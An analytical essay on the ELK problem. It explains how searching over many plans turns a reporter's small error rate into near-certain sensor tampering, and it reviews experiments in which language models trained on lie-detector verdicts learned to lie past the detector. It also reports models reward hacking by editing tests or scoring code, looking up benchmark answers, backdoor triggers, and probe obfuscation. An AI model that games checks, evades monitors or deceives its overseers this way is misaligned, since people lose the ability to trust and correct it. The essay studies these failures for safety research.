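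Plan approval is the use in the SmartVault example, and the ELK report describes it most fully. Labelling ranks higher because it changes a model, and the change affects every later use of that model. The ranking is rough, though. Filtering a fixed set of recordings may well be less demanding for the reporter than searching through billions of plans, since nobody chose the recordings for their ability to get past the reporter.

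A person using the reporter for advice reads its answers, weighs them with whatever else they know, and decides. For example, they might choose among three plans, none of which was found by searching for plans that get favorable answers from the reporter. ARC comes close to describing this in several places but doesn't present it as a use. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano considers an AI that buys a stock because it expects a merger. He wants it to tell its owner about the merger and about the executives' talks from which it inferred one, but he doesn't say what the owner would do with the information. Christiano and colleagues also describe people who can't tell whether a factory their AIs are building in Tanzania is making drones to kill them. The immediate problem for Christiano and colleagues is that people have so little idea what is going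 on.

Friedl and colleagues come closer still, because they see the purpose of ELK as learning facts hidden from the person asking. In one of their examples, an AI receives weather reports giving the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and has to say whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The AI that does the task also answers the questions, so there is no separate reporter. They suggest that an AI trained to act in the world could be scored on both the task and its answers and receive, for instance, the lower of the two scores. That score depends on whether the evaluators judge the answers correct, and gives no extra credit for answers that report good news.

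The choices made through the delegation scheme steer the AI's search over actions, so the reporter has to withstand the whole search, as it does in the SmartVault. This makes the scheme different from advice, even though a person asks all the questions.

In an audit, an inspector questions a finished model and reports the result, and developers neither train on the verdict nor use it to choose between models. If they retrain until the inspector finds no problems, they are using the verdict as a slow form of reward. The ELK report does not set out auditing as a use for the reporter. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post touches on it when Christiano discusses backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. He distinguishes recognising a backdoor when someone supplies the trigger from finding one in a model "at rest". He calls the second task a kind of auditing game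 and expects it to be very difficult.

Christiano's later writing suggests why auditing has had a small place in ARC's plans. In *returning to arc*, he says detecting misalignment is important work that could support regulation or persuade developers to act, but he doubts that developers would have a good response. They could put more effort into existing methods, which may stop working no matter how hard they try, or slow down, which he expects to get steadily harder.

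## The argument that rewarding or approving actions creates the demand

When people reward or approve actions on the strength of a reporter's answers, some process tries one action after another and keeps whatever gets a good answer. A mistake that would hardly matter in a single conversation can then decide what happens. Christiano and colleagues do not set this argument out in steps, but it needs four premises:

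1. People use the reporter's answers to decide which actions to reward or carry out.
2. The search over actions is strong enough to reach some that the reporter wrongly passes as safe.
3. Those actions score at least as well as honest ones.
4. Nobody notices and corrects the error before it does serious harm.

"Search" here includes training on rewards, which tries many actions and reinforces those that score well. If all four premises hold, the system will sooner or later carry out an action that was wrongly approved, or learn to take such actions, and people will find out too late. Preventing this requires a reporter with no errors that the search can reach.

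### What a search does to a small error rate

Suppose one candidate plan in 100 tampers with the sensors, and the reporter catches 99 of every 100 tampering plans. If the vault picked a plan at random, the owner would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of undetected tampering, and might well accept that risk.

But the vault compares many plans and picks the best. Write ε for the share of plans that tamper and get past the reporter, and n for the number of plans the search considers. If each plan is an independent draw, the chance of meeting at least one wrongly passed tampering is

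P = 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

| Plans considered | Wrongly passed tamperings to expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 0.99995 |

If tampering plans that the reporter wrongly passes always get the top score, the search picks such a plan whenever it finds one, so the last column is also the chance that the vault tampers with its own sensors. When the search covers 100,000 plans, a reporter that catches 99 per cent of tampering gives almost no protection. Even a search of 1,000 plans is risky if the vault runs a new one every night, because the chance that it has tampered at least once is about 50 per cent after a week.

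To keep the risk of a single search under 1 per cent, ε has to be below roughly 0.01/n. For 100,000 plans that is one in 10 million, so the reporter could miss only one tampering plan in 100,000. For a billion plans, it could miss only one in a billion. No fixed accuracy is good enough for every search, which is why the argument leads to the demand for no reachable error at all.

Real searches don't draw plans independently, which can make a bad plan either less or more likely to turn up. Suppose plans come in families of 100 near-copies, and the reporter misjudges either every plan in a family or none of them. Then 100,000 plans amount to only 1,000 independent draws, and the chance of meeting a bad one falls from 0.99995 to about 0.10. But many searches keep the best plans so far and try variations on them. If partial tampering raises the score a little, such a search will move towards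 full tampering, and it may find an error that random draws would almost never hit.

Guided searches have found serious weaknesses in very strong systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, describes an AI that the group trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of its games. At the time, the group knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

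### Consulting the reporter only once

The owner could avoid the multiplication by not using the reporter to score plans. The search would choose a plan by its picture alone, as in the original vault, and the reporter would then answer one question about that plan. If the plan involves tampering, the reporter would miss it one time in 100, however many plans the search considered.

Screening plans with the reporter works only if the reporter's mistakes are unrelated to what makes a picture look good. A human simulator, which answers as a person looking at the picture would, approves exactly the plans that a search for convincing pictures will find.

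The risk also depends on what the vault does after a "no". If it moves on to the next-best plan, and the best hundred plans all involve tampering, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, assuming the reporter's misses are independent. If the vault stops and calls the owner, the risk stays at one in 100, but the diamond is unprotected until the owner comes up with another plan.

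Christiano wants a reporter to do more than provide a single veto. In an interview with Filan (2021), he describes a search that uses the beliefs a model reports about each action to pick the one whose resulting world looks best to people. He says that to keep up with other AIs, people would probably turn this into a reward function for training instead of having the system write instructions for a person to follow.

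### Searching less hard

If an error affects one plan in 10,000, a search through ten plans has only about a one in 1,000 chance of including an affected plan, so people could search less.

They could also keep the plans close to what someone they trust would propose. Suppose a careful operator, or a model trained to imitate one, proposes the plans, and the vault picks at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent. If one in 10,000 proposals involves tampering that the reporter wrongly passes, then at worst all of these land in the top 1 per cent, where they make up one plan in 100. In general, picking at random from the top fraction q makes bad plans at most 1/q times as common as they were among the trusted proposals, no matter how well they score. This technique, called quantilization, limits the damage without requiring a perfect reporter, as long as the operator rarely proposes tampering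 that would fool it.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers an extreme version, in which developers train an AI only to match recorded demonstrations. The post rates the risk that a main system will exploit a "helper" model, such as a reward model, that is used to train or check it. It rates this risk as low to medium for imitation and high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, though it calls these ratings subjective. It also notes that imitation is limited to around human performance.

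ARC would probably point to that limit. Plans that a trusted person might have proposed may not stop a skilled thief, which is why the vault has an AI. Christiano and colleagues accept that people could avoid the danger by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. They worry that such systems will be very effective, and that someone will then have strong incentives to build one. Christiano gives Filan the example of an AI whose advice makes a company more successful but carries some chance of disaster every year. Those who accept that tradeoff, he says, outcompete those who refuse it and end up steering the course of humanity.

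This is a reason to expect that somebody will run a hard search, but it doesn't apply to an owner who faces an ordinary thief and has no competitors. A modest search and a good but imperfect reporter may be enough for that owner.

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that any approach that aims an AI at the output of a grader is doomed, because the AI then has an incentive to look for plans the grader overrates. An agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart judge thinks a plan will produce doesn't care about the diamonds themselves. But the essay also argues that an error-free grader is unnecessary, since it is easy to think of plausible ways for training to go well without one. For example, an AI rewarded in ordinary situations involving diamonds might come to want the diamonds, and would then have no motive to look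 for plans that fool the reporter.

The essay and the ELK report largely agree about what would happen to the SmartVault, which is built to search for high scores. They differ over whether a capable AI has to work that way. The objection is stronger against using answers as rewards, because a reward can reinforce only what the AI does in training. A plan that would fool the reporter has no effect if the AI never tries it, whereas an explicit search can find it directly.

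Over a long training run, however, a model tries many things. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls reward hacking in coding tasks a well-documented problem in frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. Researchers have tested whether the same thing happens when the score comes from a lie detector by training models on the detector's verdicts.

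### When tampering scores best

A search can find a tampering plan that would be wrongly approved and still choose an honest plan because it scores higher. If the thief is clumsy and dozens of ordinary plans stop him with near certainty, tampering can at best tie for the top score. If ten plans tie and one of them tampers, a random choice among them picks tampering one time in ten. The premise that the search will choose tampering is most plausible when honest plans rarely succeed.

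Christiano and colleagues give an example of how large the gap can be. They suppose that, over some range of situations, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief and a 1 per cent chance of tampering so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2 per cent of the time. Some plans share a feature that looks innocent, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, which corrupts neighbouring locations and is a first step towards taking over the camera. Among these plans, the chance of tampering is 49 per cent and the chance of stopping the thief is still 1 per cent, so the diamond appears safe about half the time.

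The paper uses these numbers to design a consistency check for reporters, but they also show what a search would do. A person who sees the diamond in place thinks it equally likely that the diamond is safe and that there has been tampering. A human simulator would therefore put the chance that the diamond is safe at about 1 per cent for plans in general and 25 per cent for plans with the memory feature. A direct translator would say 1 per cent for both. If the search ran on the human simulator's answers, it would favour plans with the memory feature by 25 to one, even though the simulated person is suspicious of every picture.

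Tampering may also score well because honest outcomes are hard to understand. Christiano asks Filan to imagine an AI that shows people ten videos of possible futures, nine of them incomprehensible and one that makes perfect sense. People will choose the one that makes sense. The AI may have produced it by putting the world in order, or by interfering with people's ability to see what is happening.

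Real models have already raised their scores by cheating. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw models try to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, and often succeed. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and performance fell by about 15 per cent when Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Neither case involved a reporter, so these examples support only the claim that cheating can score higher than honest work.

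The obvious remedy is to add checks that lower the score of tampering. Suppose the owner puts a scale under the pedestal, and it catches nine in ten of the bad plans that get past the reporter. The share of bad plans falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. A search through 100,000 plans then has about a 63 per cent chance of finding a bad one, the same as a search through 10,000 plans without the scale, so searching ten times as many plans cancels out one such check. Five independent checks of this quality would reduce the share to one in a billion, and the risk in a search through 100,000 plans to about one in 10,000.

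But the checks have to fail independently. Suppose all five send their readings to the same recorder, and one in 1,000 of the plans that fool the reporter can also rewrite the recorder. The five checks then remove only 999 in 1,000 of the bad plans, and the risk for the same search is about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher. A search that rewards plans for passing every check will favour those that exploit such a shared weakness wherever there is one.

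ARC also has a more general reason not to depend on extra sensors. Christiano and colleagues think it would be dangerous and unstable to keep adding them to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. One of the best sensors is a person who visits the vault and writes a report. In the worst case they describe, the vault's AI, probably working with others, incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. That is much harder than fooling a scale, and for weaker systems, separate physical checks may well be the cheapest protection.

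### High-stakes and low-stakes decisions

Christiano, in *low stakes alignment* (2021), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. For example, a jeweller who occasionally loses a cheap ring may never need a perfect reporter. Decisions are high-stakes when one or a few of them can do irreversible harm. In his interview with Filan, Christiano describes a system that behaves well except that once in every quadrillion decisions it starts killing everyone, which would leave its average performance looking excellent.

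For the low-stakes case, Christiano gives a formal target. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can cost, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from its results. The system should end up within about

ρ · k · √T

of the total value that an aligned system would have achieved, up to a constant factor.

Suppose a vault guards a new $100 ring every night, and it takes a week to inspect a ring and retrain the system, so that ρ is $100 and k is 7. Over 10,000 nights, ignoring the constant, the formula allows a loss of $70,000 out of rings worth $1 million, or 7 per cent. Over a million nights, it allows 0.7 per cent. The system may do badly for a while whenever it finds a new trick, but retraining removes the trick, and losses become a shrinking share of the total. If the vault instead holds a single diamond worth $1 million, ρ is $1 million,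 and the formula gives no protection because it allows a loss far greater than the diamond's value.

The target comes from adding up how much worse the system did on each decision than an aligned one would have done. If the training loss is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, a standard result in online learning keeps this sum within the order of √T. A neural network's loss is not convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold. He says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this, though he doesn't have a proof.

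So if stakes are low and developers keep retraining, the owner can tolerate a reporter with errors that the search reaches. This is probably the best objection to the whole argument, but it depends on retraining with a correct measure of how good each decision was. If an expert inspects the rings, swapping a gemstone for a glass copy counts as a loss, and the system learns not to do it. But if nobody can tell glass from a gemstone, and the measure comes from the reporter that approved the swap, every round of retraining reinforces the swap.

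This explains how Christiano could set high-stakes decisions aside in his own research and still need ELK. He studies the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and he thinks finding one probably requires "knowing what the model knows". *low stakes alignment* adds that low stakes don't make a situation safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can still get worse one small step at a time.

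*low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal research notes, considers a hard-to-classify catastrophe that requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful in itself. The notes suggest either counting each precondition as a harm or treating the whole catastrophe as a high-stakes failure. Counting them as harms would let retraining deal with them one by one, if someone recognises them as preconditions for the catastrophe.

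According to the same notes, high-stakes training needs a trustworthy way to tell which episodes are catastrophic, even if it is slow and expensive. Developers could then run the AI on every possible state of its environment and train it on every catastrophe they found, which would work in principle but take exponential time. A practical substitute is adversarial training, where a second AI looks for situations in which the first one fails. Developers could use this to look for the reporter's errors before the vault's AI does. But they would still need a way to recognise an error when they found one, which was the original difficulty with sophisticated tampering.

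Correcting the errors that people do find has a drawback too. The notes quote a warning from Christiano about using tools for understanding a model to find its failures and then training them away. After many rounds, developers may have removed the failures they can understand and kept the ones they can't. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says human feedback can help when the helper model keeps learning, but warns that the main system may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people giving feedback.

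### From reachable actions to training outcomes

The four premises, if true, show only that one finished reporter, used with one predictor and one search, must be right about every bad plan that the search can reach and would prefer. If people train the AI whose computation the reporter reads, the reporter must also stay right as that AI changes. This is weaker than requiring honesty in every situation, because errors about plans the search can't reach do no harm, and false alarms do harm only if they rule out every good plan.

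ARC's rule instead concerns what a training method might produce. If a method produces a human simulator in one run out of ten, the search over plans can't make that outcome more likely, because it starts after the reporter's training has finished. If the owner could tell a human simulator from a direct translator, the method would be good enough for the vault, but ARC's breaker would still reject it.

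The multiplication sometimes applies to training outcomes. If each training run independently has a one in ten chance of producing a human simulator, an owner who trains ten reporters has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one. If the owner then keeps whichever reporter approves the most plans, they are likely to keep a human simulator, but they can easily avoid this by not selecting reporters that way. An owner who needs a new reporter for each of 20 successive predictors has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one human simulator. This is a good reason to want a method that fails much less often than one time in ten, but it doesn't require a method with no plausible failure.

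The argument is also stricter about rare and arbitrary errors than ARC's rule. The ELK report relies on regularisation to deal with them, but a large search over plans may find any that remain. A method could therefore pass every round of the builder-breaker game and still give the vault an unsafe reporter.

Deriving ARC's rule from how the answers are used requires a further premise, for instance that people can't tell which kind of reporter a training run has given them, or that they must choose a method before seeing the predictors it will have to work on. Christiano and colleagues have reasons of this sort, such as their fear of methods that suddenly stop working, and those reasons would apply even if nobody ever searched over actions.

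## Experiments that train models on a lie detector's verdicts

If a search keeps whatever a reporter approves, training a model on a fallible lie detector's verdicts should teach it to get past the detector. Researchers at FAR.AI tested this with detectors that missed a known share of lies. After training, one model lied in more than 90% of its answers, while another was more honest than it was before training. The outcome depended mostly on how many lies the detector caught, but also on the training method.

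### Paying experts to check suspicious answers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, consider a developer who can't afford to check everything a model writes. Cheap labellers don't recognise a good lie and tend to prefer it to a disappointing truth. Experts recognise it and mark it down, but they are expensive. In a talk on this work, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) says that closely checking a single transcript from a coding agent could cost thousands of dollars.

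The developer has experts check a small sample of answers, trains a lie detector on that sample, and runs the detector over the rest. Experts judge the answers it flags, cheap labellers judge the others, and the developer trains the model on all these judgments. The detector's verdicts are therefore an indirect training signal, since they affect the model only through the labels.

To test the procedure, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations written by language models. Each conversation gives an AI assistant some background facts, at least one of them awkward, then a user's question and two possible answers. In one conversation, a smartphone app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies there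 was one and mentions a 12 per cent rise in usage.

An answer in this dataset counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the background facts, so the experimenters knew the truth in every case, and anyone who read the facts could check it. The conversations are therefore closer to ARC's easy episodes than to the tenth theft. A detector that predicted what a careful reader would call a lie would do just as well as one that picked up what the model itself knew, so the experiment cannot distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator. It can still test whether training leads a model to exploit a detector's mistakes.

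The detector takes the activations from the model's middle layer at the end of an answer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is a lie. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 per cent of the conversations and could then choose the probability above which it flagged an answer. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. To catch more than 99 per cent of the lies, they had to flag over 10 per cent of the honest answers.

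### When a lie pays

No people took part as labellers. Cundy and Gleave gave every answer a score: 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie it flagged. A simulated labeller then chose between the two answers at random, with odds set by the scores:

P(truth preferred) = e^(score of truth) / (e^(score of truth) + e^(score of lie)).

Under this rule, an undetected lie beats the truth about 73 per cent of the time. Cundy and Gleave say that a flagged lie beats it 5 per cent of the time, but their scores imply 12 per cent. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same scores, also gives 12 per cent.

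Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies. The average score of a lie is then

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

a formula that Cundy and Gleave give in a slightly different form. A model that can't tell which of its lies will pass gains by lying only if 2 − 3t is greater than 1, that is, if the detector catches fewer than one lie in three.

A model that can tell will lie where the lie passes and tell the truth everywhere else. Its average score is

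2(1 − t) + t = 2 − t,

which is greater than 1 whenever t is below 100 per cent. Neither of these break-even points appears in the two papers, and both rest on a simplification. They treat the scores as the model's own reward, whereas the real models learned from a second model's imitation of the labels and paid a penalty for changing too much.

| Share of lies caught | Undetected lies among 58,500 training pairs | Average score for always lying | Average score for lying only where the lie passes |
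|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 39,000 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 57% | about 25,200 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| 70% | about 17,600 | −0.10 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 5,850 | −0.70 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 585 | −0.97 | 1.01 |

A model that always told the truth would score 1 in every row. The last column assumes that each question has only one possible lie. A model that could reword a lie until it passed would score close to 2 on every question, even against a detector that caught 99 per cent of ordinary lies. So for an ideal optimiser, any flaw in the detector makes lying score higher than honesty, as the argument from search implies.

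But a real model has to learn which lies pass, and a better detector leaves it fewer examples of them to learn from. With a detector that catches 99 per cent of lies, only 585 of the 58,500 training pairs contain a lie that got through.

The same formula shows why a developer might take the risk. Cundy and Gleave found that a detector trained on only 300 examples could catch 80 per cent of lies while flagging 5 per cent of honest answers. If there were 120,000 answers to label and one in ten was a lie, experts would have to check about 18,000 answers, including those needed to train the detector, and a lie would score −0.4 on average. If the experts instead checked the same number of answers chosen at random, each lie would have only a 15 per cent chance of being checked, and lying would score higher on average than honesty, even for a model that had no idea which lies would pass.

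### How often the trained models lied

Cundy and Gleave worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and compared two ways of training it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses existing pairs of answers and adjusts the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, so the model writes no answers of its own during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write eight answers to each question and reinforces the ones that a reward model scores highest. The reward model is a separate network trained to predict which answers the labellers would prefer.

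GPT-4o then judged which of the trained models' answers were lies. It agreed with human judges 91 per cent of the time.

| Training | Share of lies the detector caught | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before any of this training | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the deception rate dropped steeply once detectors caught more than about 70 per cent of lies. With less sensitive detectors, the model lied in the great majority of its answers, and nearly all of those lies got past the detector it had trained against. According to the simplified arithmetic, a model that lied indiscriminately would lose out once the detector caught a third of lies, so the GRPO models must have learned something about which lies pass.

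DPO models lied less than GRPO models, and their deception rate rose smoothly as the detector got worse. It stayed below 25 per cent for what Cundy and Gleave regard as realistic detectors. With the 82 per cent detector, the labellers preferred lies about 23 per cent of the time, not far from the 15 per cent of the time that the model lied. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO gives a model too little feedback to learn which wording fools the detector, since it sees only one pair of answers per question, while GRPO lets it try eight and find out which does best.

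A penalty for drift also made a large difference. GRPO maximises

reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Here the reference was a copy of the model fine-tuned on the preferred answers, before any GRPO. A lie is worth learning only if the extra reward exceeds the cost of the drift it requires.

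With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, the deception rate fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave increased β, the weight of the penalty. When they cut β from its usual 0.1 to below 0.05, about 90 per cent of the answers became undetected lies. At the weakest setting, the model used the same stilted, hedging template every time. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90 per cent of lies, and it made no significant difference to DPO. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could rely on a strong penalty, because training for reasoning models uses ever smaller values of β.

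These results count against the simplest version of the argument from search. A detector that misses one lie in 20 would be useless in the vault, where a single miss can decide the outcome. Yet the GRPO model wrote 150,000 answers while training against a detector with that miss rate and still ended up mostly honest. Training changes a model's general habits, and a few undetected lies have little effect on those habits unless the reward model has learned what the lies have in common.

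How accurate the detector must be depends on how quickly the reward model learns. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model, trained on the scores themselves and not just on which answer won, the GRPO model lied in about 90 per cent of its answers with a 70 per cent detector and about 25 per cent with an 88 per cent detector. It generally lied more than the model trained with the ordinary reward model at the same detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to discover a detector's weak spots, which would raise the accuracy developers need.

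The GRPO model that lied 93 per cent of the time also learned to evade the detector only as far as the reward required. Almost all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. The model began as an ordinary chat model trained to be honest, and it had no goal of its own that hiding would serve. The result therefore doesn't show how training on a detector's verdicts would affect a model that was already trying to avoid detection.

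### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with CISPO, a close relative of GRPO, on five Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen models, from 600 million to 32 billion. They adjusted the drift penalty automatically so that models of every size could drift roughly the same distance from their reference models.

They mostly report undetected deception, the share of a model's answers that are deceptive and that the detector rates as less than 99.9 per cent likely to be lies. This threshold is lenient, since a detector set this way caught only about 80 per cent of lies in the earlier study. Some of the lies they count as undetected would therefore have set off the more sensitive detectors used in labelling.

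With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 14 per cent in the 405-billion one. One would expect the reverse if larger models were simply better at finding the detector's mistakes. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

Part of the fall has little to do with the detector. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80 per cent of the time and the largest less than 20 per cent. The smallest models' answers were often deceptive because they made up things that weren't in the background facts. Since the drift penalty keeps a trained model near its starting point, a model that starts out more honest tends to finish more honest. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's honesty and the reward model's preference for undetected lies generally had effects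 of similar size.

That preference grew with scale when the detector caught 80 per cent of lies or fewer, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but showed no clear trend with better detectors. Using a larger model didn't make up for a poor detector. In a variant where the models wrote the training answers themselves, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lied in 78 per cent of its test answers after training with a detector that caught 60 per cent of lies. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lied in 84 per cent after training with a detector that caught 64 per cent.

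The follow-up also suggests that the earlier study undercounted deception. Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o sort answers into truthful and deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions, which also covered misleading omissions, and applied both versions to 200 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70 per cent detector. GPT-4o labelled 57.5 per cent of the answers deceptive under the older instructions and 74 per cent under the newer ones. In the 33 cases where the verdicts differed, a human annotator who couldn't see either one agreed with the newer verdict 28 times. In one example, a museum's AI assistant told the curator that gala preparations were going smoothly and left out that a prized Ming vase was probably a fake. A model under pressure to get lies past a detector may drift towards this kind of answer, and a count of outright contradictions will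 miss much of it.

### Detectors trained on other lies

In the main experiments, the detector was trained on the same kind of conversation that it was later tested on. With that advantage, a detector set to catch 90 per cent of lies flagged fewer than 3 per cent of honest answers in all but the smallest models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then trained detectors on MASK, a separate test set whose instructions pressure a model to lie, and used them to label DolusChat. The trained models were about as honest as before, at least when the detector was sensitive and the model large, but the detectors raised many more false alarms. For Qwen models, a detector set to catch 90 per cent of lies flagged more than 30 per cent of honest answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a detector set to catch 99 per cent of lies flagged about half of honest answers.

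Something similar happened when the detector was trained on other AI systems' answers and then judged the model's own. At the more sensitive settings, it flagged over half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Experts would then have to read most of what the model wrote, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

A developer could skip the experts and mark down every flagged answer, honest or not. In Cundy and Gleave's setting, this would save about 48,600 expert judgments. In their first trials, it worked about as well as the full procedure when the detector caught 80 to 90 per cent of lies, but deception rose again with more sensitive detectors, perhaps because false alarms on honest answers gave the reward model clues about how the detector worked. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see that rise, even with a detector that flagged half of the honest answers.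 They tentatively suggest that plainly honest answers may still have scored better on average than evasive ones.

A detector may not catch the same share of new kinds of lie either. Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector flagged only 9 per cent of the lies that the 8-billion-parameter model told without being instructed to deceive, and 2 per cent of such lies from the 70-billion one. By the formula above, these lies would score 1.73 and 1.94 on average, so a model could gain by telling them without knowing anything about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard the detector as broken, since many of the lies were subtle and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. But other work also suggests that detectors often respond to something other than dishonesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026)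 tested eight earlier detectors, including one trained on DolusChat, and each failed at least one test for misleading cues.

In all these experiments, someone could have recognised the lies. Experts supply the detector's training examples and settle the cases it flags, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that they considered only deception visible from the conversation. No expert could label the transistor attack that ARC imagined. A developer might find that a detector catches 99 per cent of the lies that experts understand, but have no way to measure its accuracy on lies they don't understand. If it caught fewer than a third of those, training would reward the model for telling them.

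### Probes placed directly in the reward

Cundy stresses that the detector was never part of the reward in his experiments. It also read the activations of the original model, which training did not alter, so the trained model could fool it only by choosing different words. ARC's cake-making example has the same separation between the model being read and the model being trained. To check whether this separation had made their results look too good, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new detector on the trained models' own activations. The rates of undetected deception barely changed.

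Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, put deception probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, directly into the reward. Models trained this way could learn to obfuscate, but a strong enough drift penalty, or enough weight on the probe's verdict, prevented it. Other researchers have found more generally that models can be trained to evade monitors.

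In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had some success using probes as a direct reward to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked claims written by Gemma 3 12B and judged Gemma's attempts to withdraw or correct the false ones. The researchers trained probes to imitate these verdicts because running a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as asking Gemini. One set of probes picked out doubtful claims, and another rewarded Gemma for dealing with them well.

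The complete system hallucinated 58 per cent less than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting its corrections into the text as it wrote, which improved what it wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. So most of the gain depended on probes that kept running after training.

Prasad and colleagues recognise ARC's worry that a flexible model can fit limited training data in many ways and then go wrong on new cases. They hope to avoid this by using very simple probes on features the network already has, which leaves fewer ways to fit the data. They are betting that the simple rule is the right one, much as ARC initially hoped that the direct translator would be easier to learn than the human simulator. Their training also avoided the hardest problem, because the reward probes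 read a frozen copy of the original model. Gemini could look up the answers, so the probes learned from labels that were mostly right.

### Flagging suspicious training data

Developers can also use a detector to remove bad examples before training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether detectors could pick out such examples without anyone specifying in advance what was wrong with them. The idea, from Christiano's 2022 post on anomaly detection, is to learn what a model's internal activity looks like when it behaves normally and flag whatever looks different.

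The experiment used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on a dozen simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparing city populations and judging sentiment. The models learned to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another group, which included Bob. The detectors were fitted to the model's internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to flag the Bob-like cases among harder questions.

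Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen abnormal case above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On several arithmetic tasks, the best detectors scored almost exactly 1. On the population task, the best detector for Llama scored only 0.58, although the model had clearly learned to treat the two groups of names differently. Averaged over the tasks, the best method scored 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

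That method had the advantage of using the unlabelled test cases too, which puts it roughly in the position of a developer who collects odd behaviour as it appears and keeps improving the detector. Methods that had to catch the abnormal behaviour the first time it appeared averaged at most 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection might be useful when stakes are low, but that both the detectors and the ways of testing them would have to improve before high-stakes use.

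Their experiments only tested detection, so they don't show how a model trained on the filtered data would have behaved. The experimenters also created the faulty rules themselves, so they knew which cases to count as abnormal. In an earlier version of the data, every normal case used the name Alice and every abnormal one used Bob. The detectors did better on that version, probably because they could use the name instead of the reasoning.

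Adding more detectors may not make up for one weak one. Johnston and colleagues tried many, based on different ways of summarising a model's activity, and most succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The scores of two standard activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.97, and switching to a quite different description of the activations gave 0.99. Detectors based on how each part of the network affected the final answer overlapped less, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the others brought no improvement. Five such detectors would fall far short of the five independent checks that would make a hard search safe.

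## The reasons for the demand that do not depend on training

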